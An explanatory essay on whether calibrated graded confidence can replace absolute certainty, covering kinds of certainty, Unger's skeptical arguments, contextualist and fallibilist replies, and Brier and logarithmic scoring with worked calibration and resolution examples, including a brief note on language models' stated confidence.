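# Certainty and calibrated confidence: whether graded confidence can replace absolute certainty as a standard

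## What do certainty, confidence and calibration mean?

In philosophy, certainty is the highest standing a belief can have, and for long periods philosophers wanted it for whatever they claimed to know. Confidence comes in degrees, from fairly confident to very confident, and a person can express the degree as a number. Suppose a colleague says, "The meeting is on Tuesday, 90 percent," and a listener asks, "But are you certain?" The listener could mean several things, and the colleague might fairly answer no to one of them and yes to another.

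### Kinds of certainty

The listener may be asking about the colleague's state of mind. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, gives the usual definition, that a person is psychologically certain of a proposition when she believes it without any doubts. This is the highest degree of conviction, and it doesn't require good reasons. Moon, in *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no evidence for it. A person can also be unable to give up a belief without being certain of it. Baron Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), describes a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a gruesome murder, yet is tortured by doubt. If the listener is asking about psychological certainty, the colleague has already answered no by saying "90 percent".

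The listener may instead be asking about the evidence. On Klein's definition, a proposition is epistemically certain for someone when she has full warrant for believing it and there are no legitimate grounds for doubting it. A person can have either kind of certainty without the other. Fred has the conviction without the evidence, and someone else might have evidence that rules out any legitimate doubt and still feel unsure. Beddor proposes in *New Work for Certainty* that a proposition is epistemically certain for a person exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it, and Moon adopts this proposal. On this reading, the listener is asking whether the colleague should have any doubt, whatever she feels.

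The number has a similar double meaning. Beddor observes that it would be odd to agree that a baseball team is 99 percent likely to win but deny that it is 99 percent certain to win. So "90 percent" might describe how convinced the colleague is, or how strongly her evidence points to Tuesday.

Usually, though, the listener only wants to book a train, and for that she wants moral certainty. "Moral" here refers to conduct in general, not to right and wrong. In the classic definition, from René Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (translated by Jonathan Bennett, 2008), a thing is morally certain if it is "sure enough for everyday practical purposes", even though God could have made it false. People who have never visited Rome are sure that it is a town in Italy, though everyone who told them so could have been lying. Someone who finds a substitution rule that turns a long coded letter into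 sensible Latin will not doubt that she has cracked the code, though the writer might have used another code and meant something else. Descartes contrasts this with absolute certainty, which involves thinking that the thing could not possibly be false.

In the Latin version of Descartes's passage, moral certainty looks like a lower grade of epistemic certainty. The French version instead describes it as the certainty people have about matters they never normally doubt, though they know that these may, absolutely speaking, be false. Reed concludes that in the French sense moral certainty is not a kind of knowledge, since a morally certain belief can be false. It is closer to a belief that is highly rational from the believer's perspective. The French sense fits the colleague's case well, since ninety percent confidence may be enough for going to the office on Tuesday but too little for buying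 a nonrefundable ticket.

### Four accounts of epistemic certainty

Philosophers have argued more about epistemic certainty than about any other kind of certainty. Calling it the highest standing a belief can have does not explain what gives a belief that standing. Reed groups the answers into four types and finds problems with all of them.

One answer is that a belief is certain when the believer cannot doubt it. The standard example is Descartes's "I am thinking, therefore I exist". He could not doubt this even if he supposed that a supremely powerful deceiver was misleading him, because the deceiver would need someone to deceive. But a believer who has no good reason for being unable to doubt something has only psychological certainty. If she does have good reasons, then those reasons, rather than her inability to doubt, make the belief certain.

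Others say that a belief is certain when it could not have been false. But a true theorem could not have been false, so this definition wrongly counts anyone who believes it as certain, even someone who guessed. Miloud Belkoniene and Jacques-Henri Vollet, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, argue that the definition would also make any true but unproved conjecture certain, although mathematicians can have real reasons to doubt it. The natural fix is to require that the believer's grounds give the belief a probability of 1. But grounds can do that only if they have a probability of 1 themselves, which raises the same question about the grounds.

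The philosopher Bertrand Russell held that a proposition is certain when it has the highest degree of credibility. If that means the highest among the person's own beliefs, someone with poor evidence for everything would still have certainties. If it means the highest degree anyone could possibly reach, there would still be certainties in a world where nobody could have much justification for anything. Roderick Chisholm proposed a stricter test, which requires that believing the proposition be more justified than suspending judgment about any proposition at all. This may be too strict, because it is hard to think of a belief more justified than suspending judgment about whether the number of people now alive is even.

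On the last account, a belief is certain if it is immune to defeat. Klein, who defends this account, requires that the belief be warranted, that the believer be entitled to deny anything that would weaken her warrant, and that no truth would weaken it if she learned it. Reed objects that a belief can become harder to defeat without becoming more certain. Suppose a person sees what looks like a hawk from far off, and a guardian angel at once annihilates every other flying thing in the area. No truth about lookalikes now counts against her belief, but her view of the bird is as poor as before, and her belief is no closer to certainty. Reed also thinks that a person becomes entitled to deny every objection by being certain, so this entitlement cannot explain what certainty is.

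He concludes that no completely satisfactory account exists at present. This is a problem for anyone who proposes to replace certainty with a number, because it is unclear what the number has to stand in for. Giving up beliefs that are as well supported as a belief can be is a much larger loss than giving up beliefs that could not possibly be false.

Certainty can also differ in how long it lasts. Descartes allowed that an atheist mathematician can be certain of a simple truth while attending to it. But the atheist has no guarantee that human minds are reliable in general, so doubt can return once attention moves elsewhere. In Reed's reading, certainty can be either momentary or lasting and systematic, and people can probably hope only for the momentary kind.

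### Credence and calibration

High probability does not seem to be enough for certainty. Belkoniene and Vollet give the example of a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning. Its owner can be almost as confident as possible that the ticket will lose, but most people would hesitate to call the loss certain.

Philosophers describe attitudes like the ticket owner's with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, explains why it is too coarse to say only that people believe or disbelieve something. A physicist believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source, and she also believes that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion. Saying only that she believes both hides this difference. It also hides the effect of a discouraging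 research paper that leaves her still believing fusion is viable, but less firmly. Comparisons such as "more confident" help, but sometimes the size of the gap matters. A job candidate who hears that she is more likely than her only rival to get an offer will want to know whether that means 51 to 49 before she turns down another post. Titelbaum admits that numbers can suggest more precision than people's attitudes really have.

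One way to interpret a credence is as a betting price, an idea the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Someone who regards 80 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany has a credence of 0.8 that it is. Psychological certainty is a credence of 1, the top of the scale, which on this interpretation means being willing to accept any bet on the proposition that offers some gain, however terrible the possible loss. Hardly anyone is certain of much in that sense, since even people who say they are certain where they parked the car would hesitate to stake their family's lives on it.

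A confidence report is a number or phrase given with an answer to say how likely it is to be right. The colleague's "90 percent" is one. It matches her credence if she is sincere, but she could be bluffing, hedging or picking a round number. The usual check on such reports is calibration, the match between stated confidence and frequency of being right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define it as a long-run property. If a person is calibrated, 80 percent of all the statements she gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out true. If only 70 percent do, she is overconfident, and if 95 percent do, she is underconfident. In the experiments they reviewed, most people were overconfident, while weather forecasters, who had years of practice at giving probabilities, did quite well.

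Suppose the colleague makes ten claims in a month and gives each of them 90 percent. If nine turn out true, her stated confidence matches her record exactly. If six do, she looks overconfident. But ten claims are a small sample. If each claim really has a 90 percent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that exactly nine are true is only about 39 percent. The chance that all ten are true is about 35 percent, and the chance that six or fewer are true is a little over 1 percent. The listener can therefore learn very little from a score of eight or ten, while six is a fairly bad sign. If the meeting turns out to be on Wednesday, the colleague may still have been right to say 90 percent. Lichtenstein and colleagues likewise point out that one false statement does not invalidate a probability of 0.7, but that finding only 25 true statements among 10,000 independent ones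 given 0.7 would show that something was wrong.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had an argument for why 0.9 is right in such a case. *Consequences of Calibration* (Williams and Pettigrew, 2023) reconstructs it from his remark about yellow toadstools. If a person thinks the same way about every yellow toadstool, her best degree of belief that any one of them is unwholesome is the proportion that are. Likewise, if the colleague cannot tell her ten claims apart, and nine are true, the best single credence to give each of them is 0.9.

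Calibration doesn't measure whether someone knows which claim is the false one, though knowing that would be better still. Williams and Pettigrew discuss an objection from James Joyce, who imagines someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial. Exactly one of the two must be true, so she is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Similarly, a listener who learns that the colleague is well calibrated knows how her reports fare as a group, but not whether the Tuesday claim is among the nine.

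Language models can also report confidence. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain that the model produces text by choosing one of these at random, weighted by the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may produce "David" and then "Fincher". If a user asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, it may answer "75%", which is its stated confidence. Checking the model's calibration requires only its stated confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that calibration is separate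 from accuracy. They reviewed developers' reports for nine recent models and found no calibration figures. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It is an open question whether a model's stated confidence reflects a credence. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

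### Three claims that are easy to run together

The listener's "But are you certain?" can suggest that 90 percent is a failed attempt at 100. This is partly right. On Pettigrew's account of accuracy, which Williams and Pettigrew discuss, the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, so in one sense any confidence in between falls short of the ideal. But it does not follow that someone should report the ideal number when she lacks the knowledge to justify it. If Ramsey is right, the colleague who cannot pick out her one false claim does better to give each claim 0.9 than to give each claim 1.

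A much bolder claim is that graded confidence can serve every purpose that certainty serves. Bayesians, who build their theory of rational belief on credences, are the natural people to make it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as trying to show how people can think and act reasonably when almost everything is uncertain, so the scarcity of certainties hardly counts against them. Reed's list of what philosophers have wanted certainty for suggests that it is harder to replace. Certainties can end the demand for further reasons. They also let a person reason from a premise without tracking the risk that it is false, and that risk grows quickly as premises are added. If a plan needs all ten of the colleague's claims to be true, the chance that they all are is about 35 percent on the assumptions above. Beddor thinks that recent philosophers were wrong to dismiss certainty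 as an unattainable ideal, and argues that much everyday knowledge counts as certain in the right context.

Another claim is that calibration makes skeptical arguments irrelevant. Skeptics have long argued that people are certain of almost nothing, and Peter Unger's *Ignorance* (1975) is the best-known modern example. The colleague never said she was certain, so she can apparently accept their conclusion and keep reporting her confidence. Her reports are judged against a record of which claims were true, and people will either meet on Tuesday or not. This reply works best against a skeptic who attacks only certainty. It looks weaker against one who supposes that a demon is deceiving everybody about everything, because the record would then be part of the deception.

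Even if reports need not reach 100 percent, certainty may still have a role. A forecaster can be right to stop at 90 percent for rain and still treat the rain gauge's reading as given the next day. And even if certainty has no role, arguments that we lack it may still be worth worrying about. Someone who bases every decision on credences, and takes nothing as given, can still wonder whether she dreamed the gauge.

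## Do skeptical arguments show that certainty is the wrong standard?

Unger's skeptical argument in *Ignorance* has two premises: a person knows something only if she is certain of it, and people are certain of hardly anything. It follows that people know hardly anything. Stoutenburg, in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, stresses that Unger means psychological certainty, so on Unger's view people's conviction is too weak for knowledge, however good their evidence. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, describes a parallel argument about epistemic certainty. On that version, a person can be certain of something about the outside world only if she has independent evidence that logically entails it. Nobody has such evidence, so nobody knows anything about the outside world.

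Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Unger keeps certainty as the standard and gives up knowledge. Someone who is sure that people know where they live can instead conclude that knowledge doesn't require certainty, or that certainty is more common than Unger thinks. Whether certainty is the wrong standard for knowledge therefore depends on how well supported each premise is, and the scarcity of certainty can't settle it by itself.

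### Is certainty rare?

Unger begins by calling "flat" an absolute term, meaning not bumpy at all, and "bumpy" a relative one, because a surface can be bumpy to any degree. His evidence is that "very flat" means "very nearly flat", but "very bumpy" doesn't mean "nearly bumpy". Calling one surface flatter than another means either that only the first is flat or that the first is closer to being flat. If this is right, nothing can be flatter than a flat thing. As Moon recounts, Unger then observes that even a smooth block of stone looks rough under a powerful microscope, so hardly any physical object is flat.

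Unger thinks that "certain" works in the same way. Being certain means having no doubt at all, so someone who is more certain of one thing than of another is either certain only of the first or closer to certainty about it. By contrast, a person can be confident of two things and more confident of one. On Unger's account, if someone is certain that there are automobiles, nobody can ever be more certain of anything, including his own existence. Unger finds this hard to believe about automobiles and nearly everything else. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, lists another of his examples, that 45 plus 56 is 101. Most people would say they are certain of the sum, but they may be a little more certain of something simpler.

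In terms of credence, Unger claims that only a credence of 1 counts as certainty, so 0.999999 falls short. The paraphrases support this claim, but they don't show that nobody is certain of anything. Unger can't detect small doubts directly, so he has to rely on comparisons, and some people may find nothing they are surer of than the existence of automobiles. As Moon notes, a person who has never thought about deceiving demons might be psychologically certain that pizza exists, even if she ought not to be. The betting test for a credence of 1 gives Unger some support, because few people would pass it even for automobiles. But the test may measure people's feelings about terrible bets as much as their doubts.

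Unger (1974), in *An Argument for Skepticism*, gives another version that avoids the difficulty. If someone knows something, it is all right for her to be absolutely certain of it. But it is never all right for anyone to be absolutely certain of anything, so nobody knows anything. Credulous people are not a counterexample to this version, because it concerns how certain people should be. Unger sets aside cases with strange incentives, such as a god who will make many people suffer unless someone is certain that tulips are animals. In all other cases, he thinks absolute certainty is dogmatic. According to Stoutenburg, Unger's reason in *Ignorance* is that nobody should be certain that later evidence will never count against what she now believes.

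*An Immoderate Skepticism* (1974), a reply from the same year, objects that the first premise makes no sense on Unger's own view. If knowing something entails being certain of it, then asking whether a knower may be certain is like asking whether a bachelor may be unmarried. This objection seems too quick, because a thief necessarily has someone else's property, and it still makes sense to ask whether it is all right for him to have it. The second premise looks weaker, at least in its universal form. It is hard to imagine what later evidence could show someone that she did not exist when she was thinking about the question. But a skeptic could concede that case and a few others like it, and the argument would still threaten almost everything people ordinarily say they know.

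### Does knowledge require certainty?

The main evidence that knowledge requires certainty is that sentences like "I know that it's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" seem to contradict themselves. Stanley takes this evidence seriously because philosophy teachers use the same kind to show that knowledge requires truth. They expect students to notice that nobody can know that snow is purple if it isn't.

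Stanley then tries other sentences, and the parallel fails. "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds like a platitude, but "I'm certain of everything I know" does not. It also doesn't seem obviously wrong to say that one knows some things but is only fairly certain of them. After "I know that Bill came to the party," adding "In fact, he did" is pointless because the first sentence already entails it. But adding "In fact, I'm certain that he did" seems to give new information. Stanley also finds a third-person example acceptable, in which a cautious man knows which party a politician belongs to but is only somewhat certain of it.

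Beddor adds that "know for certain" is not redundant. A teacher who wants beginners to see the appeal of Descartes's project will ask what they can know for certain, because "What can we know?" is a weaker question. Beddor finds the same contrast in Italian, Romanian, Indonesian, Malayalam, Korean and Japanese. The higher standard can't be a general effect of combining similar words, because "likely and probable" doesn't mean "extremely likely". Unger, by contrast, treats knowing something and knowing it for certain as the same.

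People can also know things hesitantly. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined Jean, who is sure that he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him, he gives the right year for Elizabeth I's death, 1603, but feels that he is guessing. He once learned the date but has forgotten learning it. Radford thought that Jean knows the date without even believing it. Many philosophers replied that the case is too unclear to test a theory with.

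Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried a modified version on passersby at the University of Wisconsin. In their story, Kate has studied the date many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics, can't recall the answer and writes "1603" as a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 percent said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37 percent said yes. The survey didn't ask about certainty, but Kate has clearly lost her confidence in the story, and most respondents still credited her with knowledge. Because she studied recently, it is probably easier to credit her with knowledge than it is to credit Jean. Her case is also a better counterexample to Unger than to the view that knowledge requires belief, because a person can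 lose her certainty and still have some belief.

Unger knew of such cases and thought that people describe them loosely. In his example, a man goes straight to the place where his cuff links are, despite having doubts, and we might say that he knew where they were. Unger thinks that stressing the right words brings out their strict meaning, and that nobody would accept "He *really* knew it, but he didn't know it for *certain*." Stanley answers that stress is a poor guide to strict meaning. A man relieved to learn that his friend didn't cheat him may say, "I just *knew* you had cheated me." By Unger's method, this would show that people can know what is false.

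Stoutenburg rightly says that Unger's opponents must still explain why the original sentence sounds odd, and that their explanation must be at least as plausible as Unger's. Stanley's explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as certain of it. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" is just as odd, and it doesn't mention knowledge. This also explains why the sentence about the cautious man doesn't sound odd, since the speaker is certain and only the man she is describing has doubts.

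It is less clear whether knowledge requires epistemic certainty. "John knows that she is president, though it's not certain that she is" sounds wrong even in the third person. Stanley explains this by saying that "it's not certain" refers to the speaker's evidence, and a speaker who says that John knows something has already vouched for it. Beddor argues against the requirement more directly. If knowledge required epistemic certainty, then anyone who knew something ought to be psychologically certain of it. But an examinee with a good memory may have sensible doubts about her memory, and it seems wrong to call her irrational for keeping them. The evidence counts fairly strongly against requiring psychological certainty and somewhat less strongly against requiring epistemic certainty.

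### Replies and their costs

One reply leaves the meaning of "know" unchanged and holds that certainty is common because the standard for it varies. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, agrees with Unger that nothing can be flatter than a flat thing. But when someone calls the pavement flat, its small bumps don't matter to the conversation. When Unger points out that a desk is flatter, he makes them matter. The pavement then no longer counts as flat, but the earlier remark was still true by the standards that applied at the time. Lewis says the same about "certain". He thinks the skeptic seems to have the last word because conversational standards rise more easily than they fall, and he sees no reason to think that a higher standard is more correct.

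On Beddor's account, a claim is certain in a context if it is true in every possibility that is relevant there and that the person's certainties leave open. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.999 to Marseille's being in France and 0.001 to an elaborate geographical hoax. If nobody is taking the hoax seriously, she can set it aside and rescale the remaining 0.999 to 1, which makes her certain that Marseille is in France. If someone mentions the hoax, her credence returns to 0.999 and she is no longer certain. Stanley prefers a simpler version on which "certain" requires only enough confidence for the context, much as "tall" requires only enough height. Beddor objects that "It's certain to rain, but it could be more certain" sounds wrong, while "She's tall, but she could be taller" sounds fine. Both think that "certain" shifts with context and that knowledge doesn't require certainty, so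 they have two separate answers to Unger.

Stoutenburg objects that this kind of "flat" isn't absolute, because a road and a mirror can't both be perfectly flat if one has irregularities that the other lacks. This objection works better against the philosopher Fred Dretske than against Lewis. Dretske let the standard depend on the kind of thing in question, so that a warehouse can be empty with light bulbs in it. Lewis can agree that comparing the road with the mirror raises the standard and that the road then fails it. Another of Stoutenburg's examples is harder for Lewis. If I say I'm sure that my car is behind the building and you point out that someone may have towed it, I will stop being sure and think that I shouldn't have been sure a moment ago. If the standard had merely changed, I would have no reason to criticize my earlier self. Beddor acknowledges that people tend to judge earlier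 claims by their present standards, and leaves the problem open.

Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks whether certainty of this kind is worth having. Certainty that disappears when someone mentions a hoax can't provide the secure premises philosophers wanted from it. Reed thinks it is closer to moral certainty. Contextualists may be content with that, since they want to explain how ordinary remarks can be true. But then their reply does more to defend ordinary uses of the word "certain" than to defend the kind of certainty Descartes was looking for.

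Fallibilists reject the first premise instead. They hold that one can know something on grounds that do not guarantee its truth. A traveler can know from the timetable that her train leaves at nine, even though timetables sometimes contain mistakes. More precisely, knowledge is usually called fallible when the person's justification does not entail what she knows, so she could have the same justification even if her belief were false.

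Necessary truths cause trouble for this definition, as they did for the account of certainty as the impossibility of error, because any justification entails a theorem. If a student learns a theorem from a textbook with a few misprints, her knowledge seems as fallible as the traveler's, but on this definition it is infallible. Reed proposes replacing entailment with probability. If p is what the person knows and j is her justification, her knowledge is fallible when P(p/j), the probability of p given j, is less than 1. In his rough illustration, if 90 percent of the beliefs a process has produced have been true, the next one has a 90 percent probability of being true, even if it is a theorem that someone has deduced from other necessary truths.

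The repair works only with a suitable notion of probability. The standard rules give every logical truth a probability of 1 on any evidence, so they would make the student infallible again. Reed's illustration avoids this by defining probability as how often a way of forming beliefs leads to truth. The probability then depends on how that way is described. Textbooks in general might be right 99 percent of the time, and this textbook only 95. Reed's condition also doesn't specify how probable a belief must be to count as knowledge. Many people would hesitate to say that the owner of the lottery ticket knows it will lose, however good her grounds. On Stanley's view, people can know things they are not certain of, but nobody can properly say so about herself. Fallibilists therefore have to accept that people can't properly assert some ordinary truths about themselves.

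Klein accepts that knowledge requires certainty and denies that certainty is rare. He can hold both views because he doesn't think the highest degree of justification requires evidence that entails the belief it supports. He treats certainty as immunity to defeat, so the traveler can be certain about her train as long as nothing counts against what she read.

This account is still demanding, since it requires that no truth would weaken her warrant "even if only very slightly". Suppose the colleague from the earlier example has read on the agenda that the meeting is on Tuesday, and the person who typed the agenda once got a date wrong. Learning this would presumably weaken her warrant a little. If so, she isn't certain that the meeting is on Tuesday, and on Klein's view she doesn't know it, even if the agenda is right. She also can't survey all the truths that might count against her, so she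 may have certainty without being able to tell. Klein's account is about warrant, so it doesn't address Unger's complaint that people lack conviction. Of these replies, fallibilism seems to have the fewest drawbacks, mainly because the evidence against the first premise is good whatever one thinks about the second.

### What happens to "90 percent"

The colleague didn't have to settle any of this before saying "90 percent," because she wasn't claiming certainty. If Unger is right, she doesn't know that the meeting is on Tuesday, but she has no reason to change her number. Stoutenburg emphasizes that the argument from absolute terms is compatible with nearly perfect justification for everything people ordinarily believe. If nine of her ten claims turn out true, her lack of certainty about any of them doesn't count against her.

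The colleague's number, like certainty, depends on which possibilities she ignores, as a skeptic might point out. But ignoring an unlikely possibility changes the number only slightly. Suppose she gives a credence of 90 percent to Tuesday, 8 percent to other days and 2 percent to an elaborate prank in which there is no meeting. If she sets the prank aside, her confidence in Tuesday rises to about 92 percent (0.90 divided by 0.98). If someone then brings up the prank, she can lower it to 90 percent again. A person who had claimed to be certain would have to withdraw the claim, because any drop from 100 percent refutes it.

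Unger likewise admits to having "only a moderate amount of confidence" in his own conclusion. Hauptli objects that a defense of skepticism is no good unless the skeptic is certain of its premises, which by his own account he can't be. But an argument can be worth taking seriously even if its premises are uncertain. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in each of Unger's two premises should have a credence of at least 0.6 that both are true, and so at least 0.6 in the conclusion. Graded confidence is therefore useful to skeptics too, because it lets them argue, without claiming to know it, that people probably know very little.

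Unger can extend the argument to the colleague. Elsewhere in *Ignorance*, he holds that something can be a person's reason for a belief only if she knows it. If she doesn't know what the agenda said, it can't be her reason for thinking the meeting is on Tuesday, and neither can anything else she might mention. She would then have no reason for saying 90 percent rather than 10. Stoutenburg points out that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scarcity of certainty and needs further arguments. The premise about reasons is also doubtful. Someone who half remembers seeing "Tuesday" on an agenda surely has some reason to expect the meeting then, though a weaker one than someone who has the agenda in front of her. Anyone who thinks support comes in degrees should want to allow for this.

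To threaten a graded report, a skeptic would have to argue that the colleague's evidence gives no support to Tuesday, or no more than it gives to any other day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on skepticism notes that some skeptical arguments target knowledge directly and not justification. Other skeptics do target justification. Reed cites Richard Fumerton's *Metaepistemology and Skepticism* (1995) for an argument that skepticism undermines every epistemic status a belief might have. If that argument is right, there is no epistemic status left for a more modest number to express. Stoutenburg considers this far more serious than Unger's argument about certainty. It would be devastating to learn that people have little reason to believe much of anything, whereas it would be surprising to learn that they know little of what they think they know.

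The same story can support either kind of skepticism. A skeptic might say that a demon could be deceiving the colleague about the agenda. If the skeptic means only that she can't completely exclude the demon, she can give the possibility a tiny credence and keep her 90 percent nearly unchanged. But the skeptic may instead say that she has no grounds for thinking the demon even unlikely, since everything would look the same to her if it existed. Then she has no grounds for the tiny credence or for the 90 percent. David Hume raised a different worry, that doubting one's judgment, then doubting one's assessment of that judgment, and so on, might wear any probability away. So far, graded confidence answers only the skepticism that depends on requiring certainty. An argument against every degree of justification applies to 90 percent confidence as much as to certainty, so lowering the number doesn't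 answer it.

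## How is a confidence report scored, and does the score demand certainty?

Suppose the colleague's listener has a trustworthy answer key, a record of which claims were true, though a skeptic may doubt that anyone does. To grade the colleague's numbers, the listener also needs a rule for comparing them with that record. Under some rules, the colleague does best to say exactly how confident she is, but under others, anyone who is more than 50 percent confident does best to claim certainty.

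### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The best-known scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. He proposed a score meant to remove that temptation.

The Brier score of a report is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A report of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false. Lower is better, and a person's overall score is the average over her reports. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as modern ones.

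Suppose a claim has a chance p of being true and someone reports q. With probability p she scores (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her choice of q doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when she reports p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the best expected score. If p is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 for saying 70 percent, 0.25 for 90 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent.

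People rarely know the true chance of anything, but the same algebra works if p is the reporter's own credence. Whatever her credence is, she expects her best score from reporting it. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the confidence given to what turned out true. With natural logarithms, a report of 0.9 scores −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if the claim is true, and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it is false. The expected score is

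−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The expected score is therefore lowest at q = p, so the honest report is again the only best one. Under the Brier score, a dishonest report adds (q − p)² to the expected score. Here it adds p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Williams and Pettigrew explain in *Accuracy and Calibration* that every strictly proper score yields a similar measure of distance, which is the accuracy a person would expect to lose by swapping her probabilities for someone else's.

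The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. Someone who gives 100 percent confidence to a falsehood gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose Ruth and Omar give the same 100 answers on a multiple-choice quiz, 70 of them right, and say how confident they are in each. Ruth says 70 percent every time. Omar says 90 percent for 60 answers, and 54 of those are right. For the other 40 he says 40 percent, and 16 of those are right.

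Both are perfectly calibrated, but Omar has the lower Brier score. Ruth's is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Omar's 90 percent answers average 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and his 40 percent answers average 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. He gave 60 answers at 90 percent and 40 at 40 percent, so his overall score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to explain such gaps in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula and a short proof of it. Sort the reports into groups, so that each group contains all the reports of one number. Let w be a group's share of all the reports, r the number reported in that group, f the fraction of its claims that are true, and F the fraction of all the claims that are true. Then

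Brier score = (sum of w(f − r)²) − (sum of w(f − F)²) + F(1 − F).

The sum of w(f − r)² measures miscalibration, and it is zero for both Ruth and Omar. The sum of w(f − F)² is resolution, which is high if the groups differ widely in the share of their claims that are true. The formula subtracts resolution, so higher resolution lowers the score. F(1 − F) is the base uncertainty, and it depends only on the overall share of claims that were true. Meteorologists often call the calibration term "reliability", while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses "miscalibration", "discrimination" and "uncertainty" for the three terms.

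The base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both of them. Ruth has only one group, and 70 percent of its answers are right, the same as overall, so her resolution is zero and her score is 0.21. Omar's resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06, which lowers his score to 0.15, and all of that advantage comes from knowing which answers were less likely to be right.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way as the one that squares the gaps. Under the logarithmic score, the base uncertainty of the quiz is about 0.61, which is also Ruth's score. Omar's resolution of about 0.15 lowers his score to 0.46.

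Brier made a similar comparison in 1950, using an example in which it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale (0.21 on the modern one), while the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (about 0.10). He warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't fully show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses each part of the probability scale. He wrote that forecasts near 0 or 100 percent are generally the most useful.

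Ruth's perfect calibration also depends on treating all 100 answers as alike. Her 70 percent is much too low for the answers to which Omar gives 90 percent, and much too high for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) defines calibration relative to a choice of which propositions count as similar, and notes that even philosophers who make calibration the goal don't claim that there is one correct choice. A listener who hears that Ruth is calibrated should therefore ask which claims were grouped together to measure it.

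The formula is only informative when the groups are reasonably large. If Omar had given a different number for every answer, each group would contain one answer, either right or wrong. His resolution would then equal the base uncertainty, as if he had known everything, and his whole Brier score would count as miscalibration. Analysts usually avoid this by putting nearby numbers in the same bin, but Siegert notes that the terms may then not add up exactly to the original score.

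### Certainty as the perfect score

Only someone who assigns a probability of 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood gets a perfect Brier score of 0. In this sense, certainty is still an ideal. But that doesn't mean Omar should say 100 percent where he now says 90, or 0 percent where he now says 40.

If he did, he would be completely wrong about 6 answers in the larger group and 16 in the smaller one. His score would be 0.22, worse than his honest score and slightly worse than Ruth's.

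| Reports on the 100 answers | Calibration term | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 70 percent throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Omar: 90 or 40 percent | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Omar after rounding: 100 or 0 percent | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perfect: 100 percent for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

Rounding only adds miscalibration. It leaves Omar's resolution unchanged because the same answers stay grouped together. Brier warned that someone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

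A listener who knew Omar's past record could correct his reports by reading his "100" as 90 and his "0" as 40. But no such correction could turn Ruth's reports into Omar's, because she gives every answer the same confidence. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note more generally that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't improve resolution. Omar has to learn more about the questions to get closer to a perfect score.

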